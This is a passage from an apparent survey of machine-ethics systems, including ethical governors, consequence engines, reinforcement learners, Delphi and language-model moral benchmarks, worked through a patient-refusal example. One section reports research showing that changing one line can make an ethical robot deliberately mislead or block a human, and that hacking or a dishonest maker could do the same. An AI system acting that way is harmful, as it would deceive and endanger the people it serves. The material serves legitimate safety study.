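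Proportionality means expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military advantage. The prototype grades military necessity from 1 to 5 and collateral damage from none to high, then looks up whether the combination is acceptable. In a second scenario, an enemy convoy stands near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. Military necessity is 2, which permits low collateral damage. The governor finds an option that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

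The hard decisions are rating the mission a 2 and classing deaths in a taxi as "low" damage. People made both beforehand, with values that Arkin's group called hypothetical, and the governor only has to look up the answer that follows, which is easy. Nallur concludes that no known governor could work out whether a response is proportional.

### A governor for patients and carers

*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes a version of the ethical governor for Parkinson's patients and their carers, with four prohibitions and two obligations. The patient must not yell, use foul language, interrupt the carer or stay silent for too long. The patient must also remain until the session ends, and everyone must stay safe.

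Each rule depends on something a sensor can detect. To recognise yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes and reacts if he stays well above it for long enough. A pressure sensor in the seat shows whether he has left. Each rule triggers a set of remarks and gestures. If the patient yells, the robot may turn its head towards him and suggest that everyone calm down. If several rules apply at once, safety comes first, and the robot drops responses that have already failed.

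Shim and Arkin want to protect the dignity of both the patient and the carer, but five of the six rules concern only the patient's behaviour. A carer who belittles the patient in a calm, polite voice breaks none of the rules, but if the patient then protests loudly, the robot will tell him to calm down.

An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and warned that the robot's remarks should not blame patients. The problem arose partly because the rules about anger draw on a manual for treating substance abuse. Shim and Arkin revised the rules and remarks in response.

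Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* outlines the user study that followed. The team installed the governor on a humanoid robot, filmed simulated interventions, and interviewed people aged 60 or older about whether the robot had responded appropriately. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers* describes less accusatory wording for the robot and a plan to detect emotions from physiological data as well. Interviews about videos are a good way to find out whether a remark sounds rude, but trials in real sessions would be needed to find out whether the robot protects anyone's dignity.

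### How the consequence engine chooses

A governor of Arkin's type needs a rule for each kind of wrong action. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) instead gave a robot a simulator containing itself, the people nearby and their surroundings. The consequence engine simulates each action the robot could perform next. An evaluator scores the resulting danger to the robot and to the human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A separate logic layer uses the scores to decide which actions to recommend to the robot's controller.

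In their example, a person is walking towards a hole that she hasn't noticed, and the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | she falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | they collide before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | she falls in |

The logic layer has one rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, it recommends the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it recommends the action least dangerous for the human. Here the human's danger depends on the robot's choice and is lowest for "ahead right", so the robot takes that action and bumps into her.

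A program that added the two columns would make the same choice, because the collision totals 8 and the next best options total 10. If the collision's danger to the robot were 7 instead of 4, the total would rise to 11 and the adding program would let the woman fall. The logic layer would still recommend the collision, because it ignores danger to the robot whenever the human's safety is at stake. It would even send the robot into the hole to reduce her danger from 1 to 0, although few owners of an expensive robot would want that.

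### One person in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One had the consequence engine, and another played the human and could not detect the hole, a virtual square in the arena 60 centimetres across. For these tests, the researchers replaced the table of scores with a formula that drew the robot towards its goal and, more strongly, towards anyone in danger.

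Alone in the arena, the robot always avoided the hole on the way to its goal. When the second robot headed for the hole, the first left its own path, got in the way and made the other turn aside in every run.

The third experiment put two "humans" at equal distances from the hole, both heading for it. In 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one of them 19 times (58 per cent), including 3 runs (9 per cent) in which it rescued both. It rescued neither in the other 14. In one of these failures, the engine favoured neither human, and the robot tried to save both until it was too late for either. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes another failed run as showing "really great dithering".

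The robot dithered because the engine made a new choice every half second, with no memory of the previous one. Its rescues were largely luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one "human" first, and the robot set off before the engine detected danger to the other.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately did not add a rule for choosing between the two, because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. This is a good reason not to let engineers decide whether a child should come before an adult, but a weaker one for leaving the robot unable to stick to a choice, since hardly any ethical theory implies that two victims are better than one.

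### Asimov's laws as scores

The humanoid robot described earlier as an example of a ranking turned into numbers uses a later version of the consequence engine. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), the robot's arena contains two tables, one of which the experimenters designate as dangerous. A second humanoid robot plays the human and can give spoken orders. The first robot guesses which table the "human" is heading for from the direction of her gaze. It then simulates up to five destinations for itself: the two tables and three points along her predicted path.

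The safety of either robot depends on its predicted final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>)

This gives about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If the human's predicted safety is 0.75 or less, an action's desirability equals her safety. If it is higher, desirability depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it follows its orders, and obedience always counts for more than self-preservation. The robot switches to the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so that small fluctuations do not change its choice.

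Four experiments tested the order of the laws:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal is the dangerous table; no order | went to the safe table |
| The human orders it to the dangerous table | obeyed |
| The human walks towards the dangerous table | stopped her, coming closer to the danger than she did |
| The same, but she has ordered the robot to the other table | stopped her first, then obeyed |

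The robot behaved as Asimov's laws require in all four experiments, but the scoring rule does not guarantee this in other situations. Suppose that nobody has given an order and the robot must choose between two actions. The first leaves the human 34 centimetres from the danger, so her safety, and therefore the action's desirability, is 0.71. The second keeps her well away from the danger but brings the robot within 25 centimetres of it, so the action's desirability depends on the robot's safety and is at most 0.5. The robot would choose the first action, putting its own safety before hers, which the first law forbids. The experiments did not reveal this problem because a human who reached the dangerous table would score only 0.08, far below the threshold.

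The margin of 0.2 would not have solved the problem of the two endangered e-pucks either, because neither option leads by 0.2 if saving one is exactly as desirable as saving the other.

### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, adapted this ethical layer to a game with two buttons, one bringing a reward and the other a penalty. The first robot knows which is which, but a second robot, playing the human, has to guess. The first robot can do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button, and it assumes the human will follow its advice.

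The layer calculates how good each outcome would be for the human, q<sub>h</sub>, and for the robot, q<sub>e</sub>. One line of the program combines them into the value that the robot tries to maximise:

- ethical: q = q<sub>h</sub>
- competitive: q = q<sub>e</sub>
- aggressive: q = −q<sub>h</sub>

The ethical robot points to the correct button if the human is heading for the wrong one, and otherwise leaves her alone. The competitive robot goes to the correct button itself and blocks her if she is heading there too. The aggressive robot misdirects her if she is about to win and does nothing if she is about to lose.

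All three use the same predictions, since a robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield write that a dishonest manufacturer could corrupt a robot's ethics for profit, an owner or engineer could choose bad settings, or someone could hack the robot. They consider the risk great enough to cast serious doubt on building ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots.

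A car without explicit ethics can also be hacked, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that turning it into a weapon is much harder than doing so with a car whose ethical layer puts control of its behaviour into a few rules. That is true of the evaluation line, but a driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go simply to avoid them, so leaving out the ethical layer would not remove the predictions that an attacker needs. A separate layer also has the advantage, emphasised in their earlier paper, that people can inspect and formally verify it independently of the rest of the robot.

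Nallur worries that a typing error, such as a missing minus sign, could completely reverse the Asimov robot's priorities without any hacking.

### Three things the simulation can get wrong

The engine's final step is reliable because the recommended action follows from the scores, but the accuracy of the scores depends first of all on the simulator. The 2014 robot assumed that others would continue in a straight line at the same speed. They didn't move exactly like that, but the robot ran a new simulation every half second, so the errors shrank as it approached. Rerunning the simulation would not correct other errors. For example, the programmers had stored the layout of the arena in advance, so the robot could not respond to a change in it. Both designs also rescue people by getting in their way, and the Asimov robot assumes that a human will stop when the two are less than half a metre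 apart, although a real person might walk round it.

The second limit is how far ahead the robot looks. The e-puck's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events in each half second. The researchers used this time to test about 30 possible actions, simulating each for 10 seconds. If somebody will reach a hole in 12 seconds and the robot needs 11 to intercept her, it detects the danger only when she is 10 seconds away, which is one second too late. Simulating each action for 20 seconds would solve this but leave time for only 15 actions.

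The third is the list of actions. The e-puck's candidates were points on a grid, and the Asimov robot had at most five destinations. The humanoid robots can speak, but shouting a warning was not an option in the Asimov experiments, although most people would try it first. An engine cannot choose an action that is not on the list, however accurate its simulation. Dennis and Fisher observe that the Asimov robot's controller must already use ethical considerations implicitly when it proposes points on the human's path. They report that the Bristol researchers were working on an ethical layer that could request more options if the first ones were not good enough.

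### Why the simulation cannot separate the two refusals

In the refusal case, suppose a perfect simulator predicts the course of the infection. It gives the patient a danger score of 6 if the nurse accepts his refusal and 3 if she tries again, because he may take the drug if asked again. The nurse is in no danger either way. Like Jeremy's totals, these scores are the same in variants A and B, so the 2014 logic layer recommends trying again in both.

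The Asimov robot also considers obedience, but treating the patient's refusal as an order doesn't help it distinguish variants A and B. If his predicted safety is above 0.75 whatever the robot does, it obeys in both. If accepting the refusal would put him below that threshold, the scores still give no reason to treat A and B differently. The variants differ in why he refuses, and his reasons are not a physical result of anything the nurse might do.

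Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a simulator could include a person's emotions and other internal states, though they expect this model of the human to be the hardest part to build. The model would also have to represent whether the patient understands his illness. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can effectively detect risks to free will and autonomy. They propose a central program that makes the ethical decision using evidence from several specialised sources, possibly including a simulator. In their example, a home robot whose owner smokes should check that he knows the dangers and, if he does, let him smoke. With the patient, the robot would similarly ask what he believes about the drug before deciding whether to try again.

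A governor could respect an autonomous refusal with just a rule that blocks further persuasion when the evidence includes "the refusal is autonomous". The existing clinical governor has no such evidence. Its rule about staying applies whenever the patient has been out of his seat for too long, so the governor makes the same appeal whether he has calmly decided to end the session or fled in panic.

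### Profile of the governors and consequence engines

- Ethical theory: duties and prohibitions in both governors, with a calculation of damage in the military one; danger to humans before danger to the robot in the 2014 engine; Asimov's laws by name and scores for predicted outcomes in code in the later robot, whose classification is disputed.
- Domain: lethal force for Arkin's governor; conversations between Parkinson's patients and carers for Shim and Arkin's; preventing physical harm in small laboratory arenas for the engines.
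- Role: Arkin's governor vetoes or modifies attacks; Shim and Arkin's selects remarks and gestures; the engines evaluate candidate actions and can override the robot's current goal.
- Knowledge representation: true-or-false statements and rules in the governors; simulated positions and movements, converted into numbers, in the engines.
- Reasoning: rule checking in the governors, which depends on the evidence supplied; simulation and scoring in the engines, which depend on the simulator, the horizon and the list of actions.

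## Systems trained on rewards or human judgements: reinforcement learners and language models

The consequence engine scores its options every time it acts, using a formula that its programmers wrote. A reinforcement learner instead learns from experience which actions bring the most reward, and its builders can put ethics into the rewards, for example by subtracting points when a robot hurts someone. Developers also train large language models partly this way, with rewards based on people's judgements of the models' answers.

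### Ethics as a hidden reward

The usual formal model is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program looks for a policy, which assigns an action to every state, with the highest expected value of

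R<sub>0</sub> + γR<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>R<sub>2</sub> + …

where R<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t.

This assumes that somebody has already chosen the right rewards. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) drops that assumption and treats the correct ethical rewards as a hidden fact about the world, which the program can learn about from observations, such as a person's answer to a question. An action's value can then include what the program learns about those rewards, as well as the action's other effects.

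The first example comes from earlier work by Armstrong. A program assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possibilities, that it is ethical to bake people cakes and that it is ethical to kill them. Baking a cake scores 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people scores 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice scores 0. The expected score is 0.5 for baking and 1.5 for killing. Asking someone first and acting on the answer has an expected score of 2, so the program does that.

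The program behaves well here only because it can ask someone. Without someone to ask, it would kill, as it would whenever it judged killing more than 25% likely to be ethical. The fault lies in the rewards, which don't penalize a wrongful killing. If a wrongful killing scored −3, the expected score for killing would be 0 and the program would bake.

In the second example, the burning room, a person tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with a probability of 0.7. The long route avoids the fire but takes so long that the object may burn, with a probability of 0.05. Fetching the object earns 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one. The robot loses 10 if the object is destroyed and 0.5 for asking what the person prefers.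 If the robot itself is destroyed, it loses 20 if the person cares more about the robot and 5 if not. Abel and colleagues report these values:

| Policy | Fire, robot matters more | Fire, object matters more | No fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Ask if there is a fire, then choose | 5.7γ − 0.5 | 6.5γ − 0.5 | 10 |

They conclude that, if there is a fire, the robot should ask. But on their own figures, asking is better only if the robot is already more than 62.5 per cent sure that the object matters more. If it considers both preferences equally likely, asking is worth at most (5.7 + 6.5)/2 − 0.5 = 5.6, while the long route is worth 5.7.

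The figures are also inconsistent. The value 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which counts the object as delivered even when the robot burns. The value −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which counts it as delivered only when the robot survives. Under the second assumption, the short route would be worth −0.5 rather than 6.5 when the object matters more. The long route would then be better whatever the person prefers, and the robot would have no reason to ask.

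Both problems show how easily a mistake in the rewards or the arithmetic can change a robot's moral behaviour, even in an example with only a few numbers, though neither refutes the framework.

The framework suits the refusal case because the nurse may not know which variant she faces. Suppose the right action scores 1, the wrong one scores −1, and asking the patient for his reasons subtracts 0.2. If variants A and B are equally likely, accepting the refusal and trying again both have an expected score of 0, while asking first scores 0.8 if the answer identifies the variant. MedEthEx asks about the patient because its builders wrote the questions, but here the value of asking follows from the uncertainty. The designer still has to decide which action scores 1 in each variant, and a real patient's answer may not identify the variant.

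Finding the best policy is also hard. Abel and colleagues cite proofs that no program can always find it when the future has no fixed end, and that the problem is computable but intractable when there is a fixed end. They hope for approximations with a known limit on the error. They leave open who should teach such a robot and what it should do if its teachers disagree.

### A robot that learns reasons

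A robot trained on rewards resolves moral conflicts without anyone stating a rule for resolving them. It will push one person into a river to save several others if doing so earns a larger total reward than the alternative. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, therefore uses reinforcement learning for the robot's movements but does not base its moral decisions on rewards.

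In its running example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the river. People can also fall in by themselves, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot can learn two rules:

1. If there is a person on the bridge, do not push anyone off.
2. If there is a person in the water, rescue them.

These are default rules, which Dargasz applies using a method from the philosopher John Horty. A rule binds the robot if its condition is true, its conclusion does not contradict the other rules the robot has accepted, and no higher-ranked rule whose condition is also true contradicts it. The robot looks for a set of accepted rules that contains every binding rule and no others. When two duties conflict and neither ranks higher, there are two such sets, and the robot picks one at random.

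The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a moral judge, which may be a person, a group or a program. When the judge disapproves of an action, it gives the robot the duty it should have followed and the reason for it. Suppose the robot waits behind someone on the bridge while another person drowns. The judge answers that the robot should have attempted a rescue because there was a person in the water. The robot adds this rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it acted on. MedEthEx also learned from verdicts on cases, but it was not given reasons and had to search for a pattern that explained the verdicts.

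Separate neural networks then turn duties into movements. If the robot has a duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, a network trained for that task takes control. If it only has to avoid something, a shield blocks the actions that another network predicts would violate the duty, and the robot continues its delivery using the remaining actions.

The learning procedure needs a judge with settled views. Suppose a second judge, faced with the same conflict, says the robot should not have pushed. The published procedure adds the new ranking without deleting the old one, so each rule now ranks above the other. Each rule then defeats the other under the conditions for a binding rule, so neither binds the robot. The robot would continue its delivery regardless of the people on the bridge and in the water.

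In the refusal case, the robot could learn one rule to accept a refusal because the patient refuses, and another to try again because the refusal stems from irrational fear. Only the first rule applies in variant A. Both apply in variant B, where they conflict, and a judge could teach the robot to rank the second higher. The robot would then give the right advice in both variants and also accept the dying patient's religious refusal. But like ETHAN and MedEthEx, it needs somebody to tell it that the fear is present and irrational.

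### What happened on the bridge

Dargasz tested the design in simulated worlds made of square tiles. The judge, a small program, trained the robot to put rescues first. The comparison robot was trained with a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which calculates how much weight moral rewards need for the highest-scoring behaviour to put morality first. Each test ran for 1,000 episodes. In the tests below, both robots delivered the package every time. The table shows rescues as a share of the episodes in which somebody fell or was pushed into the water.

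| Test | Reason-based: pushes | Reason-based: rescues | Reward-trained: pushes | Reward-trained: rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dilemma | 44 | 631 of 631 | 0 | 874 of 874 |
| Danger spot moved, no retraining | 0 | 99 of 396 | 7 | 61 of 791 |
| Larger map | 40 | 568 of 577 | not trained | not trained |

In the original dilemma, the reason-based robot pushed as many times as there were episodes in which its two duties conflicted. It followed its ranking each time, but the pushes were unnecessary. The reward-trained robot learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the person in the water in time. It also learned where people fall in, and waited there instead of delivering the package first, so it was present for more accidents.

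This result is awkward for the reason-based design, since its rival did better at both duties. Dargasz defends the ranking because the judge does not know how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone off. That is a fair defence of the judge's advice, but a weaker defence of a robot that could have learned from experience that waiting was safe.

A further test started every episode in the middle of the conflict and made the outcomes uncertain. A collision pushed the person off with probability 0.5. When a person in the water had a 0.1 chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed someone off in 456 episodes and completed a rescue in 761. When the chance of drowning rose to 0.3, the robot still put rescue first, but it pushed people off more often (450 times) than it completed a rescue (413 times). Dargasz regards this consistent priority partly as a strength,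 because a robot trained on rewards might suddenly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 0.10 to 0.11. Such a change would be arbitrary, but anyone who might push a bystander into a river should consider whether the rescue is likely to succeed. Dargasz lists the robot's neglect of consequences as a limitation.

The separate networks make the robot easier to update. After the danger spot moved, Dargasz had to retrain only the rescue network, while the rival system's moral weight had to be recalculated and the whole system retrained. On the larger map, with three bridges and four moving people, calculating that weight exceeded the two-hour limit.

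The same networks limit what the design guarantees. In one test, Dargasz trained the robot with a person standing permanently on the left bridge and then moved that person to the right one. The robot pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict. Its rule still forbade pushing, but the network behind the shield had been trained only with the person on the left bridge and did not predict the collision. Retraining this network stopped the pushing, but the robot then delivered only 586 packages, because its delivery network kept steering it towards the blocked bridge. It delivered all 1,000 after Dargasz retrained that network too, with the shield switched on.

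Rewards also determine what each duty means in practice. The judge took "do not push" to require staying off an occupied bridge, but the network lost points only for pushes, so the robot stepped onto the bridge and stopped just short of the person. The judge wanted the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the robot learned to start with whoever was nearest. Dargasz calls the robot's reasoning "sound", meaning that it is morally adequate because it rests on good reasons. The logic may also be sound in the ordinary sense, but neither kind of soundness applies to how the robot turns a duty into movement.

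### Delphi: learning from 1.7 million judgements

Whereas a robot on a bridge needs to recognise two morally relevant facts, Delphi, a language model from 2021, was an attempt to cover everyday life. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgements about ordinary situations, taken from four existing collections that covered social norms, commonsense morality, short moral stories and unjust social biases such as racism and sexism. Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, had written the judgements, and Jiang and colleagues adopted them unchanged.

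The training data consist of pairs of a situation s and a judgement j. The aim of such training is to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, by maximising

sum over all pairs of log p(j | s)

If seven out of ten people call an action rude and three call it acceptable, the model can do no better than assign these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the project, concludes that even an excellent model of this kind would only reproduce the results of a poll of the same population. It would not have learned the general sense of ethics that its name, an allusion to the Greek oracle, suggests.

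The objection also affects how to interpret any accuracy score for Delphi. If a test counts an answer as correct when people agree with it, a perfect score means perfect imitation of people, including their mistakes. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi's judgements descriptive, meaning that they record what people think. This answers the charge that the researchers mistook the data for moral truth, but not the worry about how people will use the answers. A nurse who reads that she should accept a refusal will take this as advice rather than a prediction of what crowdworkers would write.

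Like Delphi, MedEthEx imitates people, but it learned from four verdicts by ethicists rather than 1.7 million by crowdworkers. More importantly, anyone can read MedEthEx's four clauses and find a case where they go wrong, whereas Delphi has no such clauses. Delphi's training objective also scores each example separately, so nothing in it forces Delphi to give consistent answers to two descriptions of the same act. Abel and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a much smaller network from 2006, which Marcello Guarini trained on cases labelled permissible or impermissible. If the training cases featured one person more often than another, the network could learn different moral rules for the two.

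### Scoring a language model's moral reasoning

People ask general-purpose language models for moral advice, although developers did not build them specifically for ethics. The models first learn to predict text from vast collections of writing, then to follow instructions. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and their preferences supply the rewards. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this ordinary training has produced a degree of moral reasoning that many researchers had thought would require hand-written moral theories or a new method of learning values. The dispute is now about how good that reasoning is.

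*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. It contains 1,000 dilemmas in which a model either advises a person or has to act itself. For these, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, each with a weight from −3 to +3. If a patient refuses a drug, for example, an expert might give +3 for asking why he refuses and −3 for suggesting that the nurse hide it in his food. A separate language model, GPT-oss-120b, checks whether a text meets each criterion. Its decisions, compared with those of human experts, had an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false matches) of at least 76 per cent in every category.

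They tested models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 500 dilemmas they planned to make public. Their main results concern the models' thinking traces, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, which some companies release only as a summary. On average across the fourteen models reported, the traces satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those about weighing conflicting considerations logically. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 27 per cent of the logical weighing criteria, GPT-5 52 per cent and the best model, Qwen3-235B, 65 per cent.

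These scores partly measure how much a model writes. Chiu and colleagues compared model sizes within five families, and the largest model never scored best. They suggest that smaller models spell out more steps and so meet more criteria. After a correction for response length, the largest model scored best in four of the five families.

A further 150 examples tested whether models can reason within a named ethical theory. The models averaged 66 per cent for Kantian ethics, 65 for act utilitarianism, 58 for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57 for David Gauthier's theory, which derives morality from agreements among self-interested people. A hospital that tells a model to follow a particular theory may therefore get better results with some theories than with others.

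### The same benchmark, read more favourably

Zhu and Lazar think the low scores are largely due to the test. They asked models to write criteria for judging an answer, as the experts had done. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89 per cent of the experts' criteria by weight, whereas its ordinary answers had scored 71. GPT-5.4 rose from 68 to 88. The models could apparently identify relevant considerations that they left out when simply asked for an analysis.

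Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own instruction to ask only for what most good answers would include. Some combined two demands, such as requiring a solution to be both suitable and humane. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that failed this instruction and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the results, which changed 5,043 of 11,450. The average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some examples:

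| Model | Score with original criteria | Score with rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

The reanalysis makes a good case that the original scores understated what models can do, but it is less convincing as evidence that they reason well. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, almost matches Claude Opus 4.6 on the rewritten test. In the criteria-writing task, Mistral 7B, another small model, captured 86 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either moral reasoning of this kind takes very little capability, or the easier tests no longer distinguish good reasoning from adequate lists. The models that rewrote and checked the criteria were also scored against them.

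Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts'. Most of the extra points concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The experts had slightly more unique points about consequences (917 against 878), while the models had more about duties, rights and autonomy (397 against 237).

How well human experts would do on the original task is unknown. Zhu and Lazar point out that without this comparison, nobody can say whether a score of 60 per cent is better or worse than human. Chiu and colleagues provide a small part of the answer. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality analyses of about 500 words defending one conclusion or the other. These averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1, so even good philosophers evidently omit some points that other philosophers consider essential.

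### Error rates in place of soundness

Chiu and colleagues wanted a test that does not favour either side of a dilemma, so they intended that experiment to give similar averages for opposite conclusions. This makes sense for disputed cases, but a model could score well on the refusal case by discussing autonomy and harm at length and still tell the nurse to try again in both variants. The hospital's designer would therefore have to test the verdicts separately.

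A language model can at least take both variants as input in the form the nurse would write them. But soundness is undefined for a network without a formal standard, so the designer can only measure how often the model errs on cases with agreed answers, and how often rewording a case without altering its facts changes the answer.

Consistency and accuracy are different measurements. A model that always recommends accepting the refusal is perfectly consistent but wrong about every patient in variant B. Suppose the designer writes 100 versions of each variant, and the model gets 97 right in A and 90 in B. Its error rate is 13 in 200, or 6.5 per cent, and its advice changes with the wording. Even a perfect result would prove less than model checking did for ETHAN. If a model makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, its true error rate could still be almost 3 per cent, since a model with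 a 3 per cent error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 100 right (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05). This limit applies only to descriptions like those in the test.

Irrelevant details affect language models' moral judgements. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that incidental emotional context can shift these judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that language models show amplified versions of human cognitive biases in moral decisions. Hooker and Kim raised a similar objection to learning from ethicists' intuitions, so models may partly have inherited the problem from people. But if a hospital's nurses all used the same model, they would all be exposed to the same errors.

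Language models have done better in comparisons with professionals. Zhu and Lazar cite Dillion and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model can rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Perceived expertise can mislead, because a fluent and balanced answer can impress readers without being right. The finding suggests that nurses would take a model's advice seriously, so its error rate matters more.

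### Training on written principles

Human preferences leave the moral standard implicit, as Delphi's crowd judgements did. Developers can instead write down principles and train a model to follow them. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described one method, constitutional AI. A model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using such principles, and its preferences supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

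Training on written principles resembles top-down construction in that people can read the principles and argue about them, but it only makes answers that fit the principles more likely, whereas a program such as MedEthEx applies its clauses directly. Take the principle "Respect a competent patient's refusal." The model that compares answers must classify a frightened patient as competent or not, and the trained model must apply that interpretation to patients absent from its training data. The document therefore belongs in the profile as the named standard, but only tests of the trained model can show which standard it applies. The two may differ, as they did in ETHAN.

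### Translating text for a prover

Zhu and Lazar note that no formal method yet exists for validating the logic of a model's moral analysis. A hybrid system could avoid part of this problem by having the language model translate the nurse's description into logic and a theorem prover reach the verdict. Under the earlier program's three rules, for example, the nurse may not try again if the patient's refusal is autonomous, which requires, among other things, that a doctor has explained the risks and the patient has repeated them correctly.

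Suppose the nurse writes, "The doctor went over the risks with him. He nodded and said he understood." The model might record that the patient repeated the risks correctly, when he only nodded and said he understood. If he also seems free of irrational fear, the prover will validly derive that his refusal is autonomous and forbid the nurse to try again. If the model instead leaves out that the doctor explained the risks, the program will wrongly permit another attempt, as it did when the doctor forgot to record the explanation.

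Small error rates compound when a verdict depends on several facts. If the model translates each of three facts correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right 0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 86 per cent of the time. The prover cannot detect the errors in the other 14 per cent of cases, because it reasons from wrong facts in the same way as from right ones.

The designer can reduce the risk by having people write and check the rules once, so that the model translates only the facts about each patient. The program can then display those facts in plain English for the nurse to confirm before it runs the prover. She would notice if the model had recorded that a patient repeated something when the patient had only nodded. She would still have to judge whether the patient's fear is irrational, as with MedEthEx.

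### Profile of the reinforcement learners

- Ethical theory: consequences in Abel and colleagues' framework, with the correct rewards unknown at first; ranked reasons in Dargasz's robot, which names no theory.
- Domain: none in particular by design; tests only in toy dilemmas and small simulated worlds.
- Role: both select actions; the shield in Dargasz's robot also vetoes them.
- Knowledge representation: states, probabilities and numerical rewards in both; Dargasz's robot adds default rules with a ranking, and neural networks for carrying out duties.
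- Reasoning: maximising expected reward, which is intractable to do exactly in Abel and colleagues' framework; logical inference from reasons to duties in Dargasz's robot, with no guarantee that the networks carry the duties out correctly in new surroundings.

### Profile of Delphi and general-purpose language models

- Ethical theory: none in code; crowd judgements for Delphi, and human preferences, sometimes with written principles, for later models.
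- Domain: everyday situations for Delphi; anything a user can describe for later models.
- Role: Delphi judges; later models mostly advise, and can select and carry out actions if someone connects them to other software.
- Knowledge representation: text as input and output, and learned numerical weights inside the model; text can express both variants of the refusal case.
- Reasoning: prediction of text by a trained network; soundness and completeness are undefined without a formal standard, so error rates and consistency under rewording take their place; in a hybrid, a prover can make the last step sound but cannot correct the translation.

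## The systems side by side, and what surveys of the field found

The hospital's designer can now put all the profiles into one table. The second column gives the standard in each system's code, and the last gives the result for the refusal case. In that case, the nurse should accept the patient's considered refusal in variant A and try again in variant B, where the patient's fear is irrational.

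| System | Theory in code | Domain | Role | Representation | Reasoning | Can it tell A from B, and what does it recommend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | duties, as minimum differences between scores | refused treatments | advises | whole numbers, logical clauses | exact; the rule fits its training cases | yes, from the autonomy score: accept in A, try again in B |
| GenEth | duties, learned from cases | any with agreed cases | drafts rules, which can select a robot's actions | as MedEthEx, with features added as needed | exact; the rule may contradict itself on new cases | yes, once ethicists enter such a pair: as MedEthEx |
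| Truth-Teller | case-by-case judgement | truth-telling | advises | networks of people and reasons | comparison by fixed definitions | only with medical reasons added; no recommendation |
| SIROCCO | case-by-case judgement | engineering | advises | ordered events | retrieval of measured accuracy | no; no recommendation |
| HERA | several, side by side | none in particular | judges | causal models | exact; slow for long plans | if the modeller adds the reason for refusing; the verdict depends on the principle |
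| Paris programs | several, side by side | none in particular | judge | logic programs with time and defaults | exact; permit what they cannot show to be wrong | as HERA |
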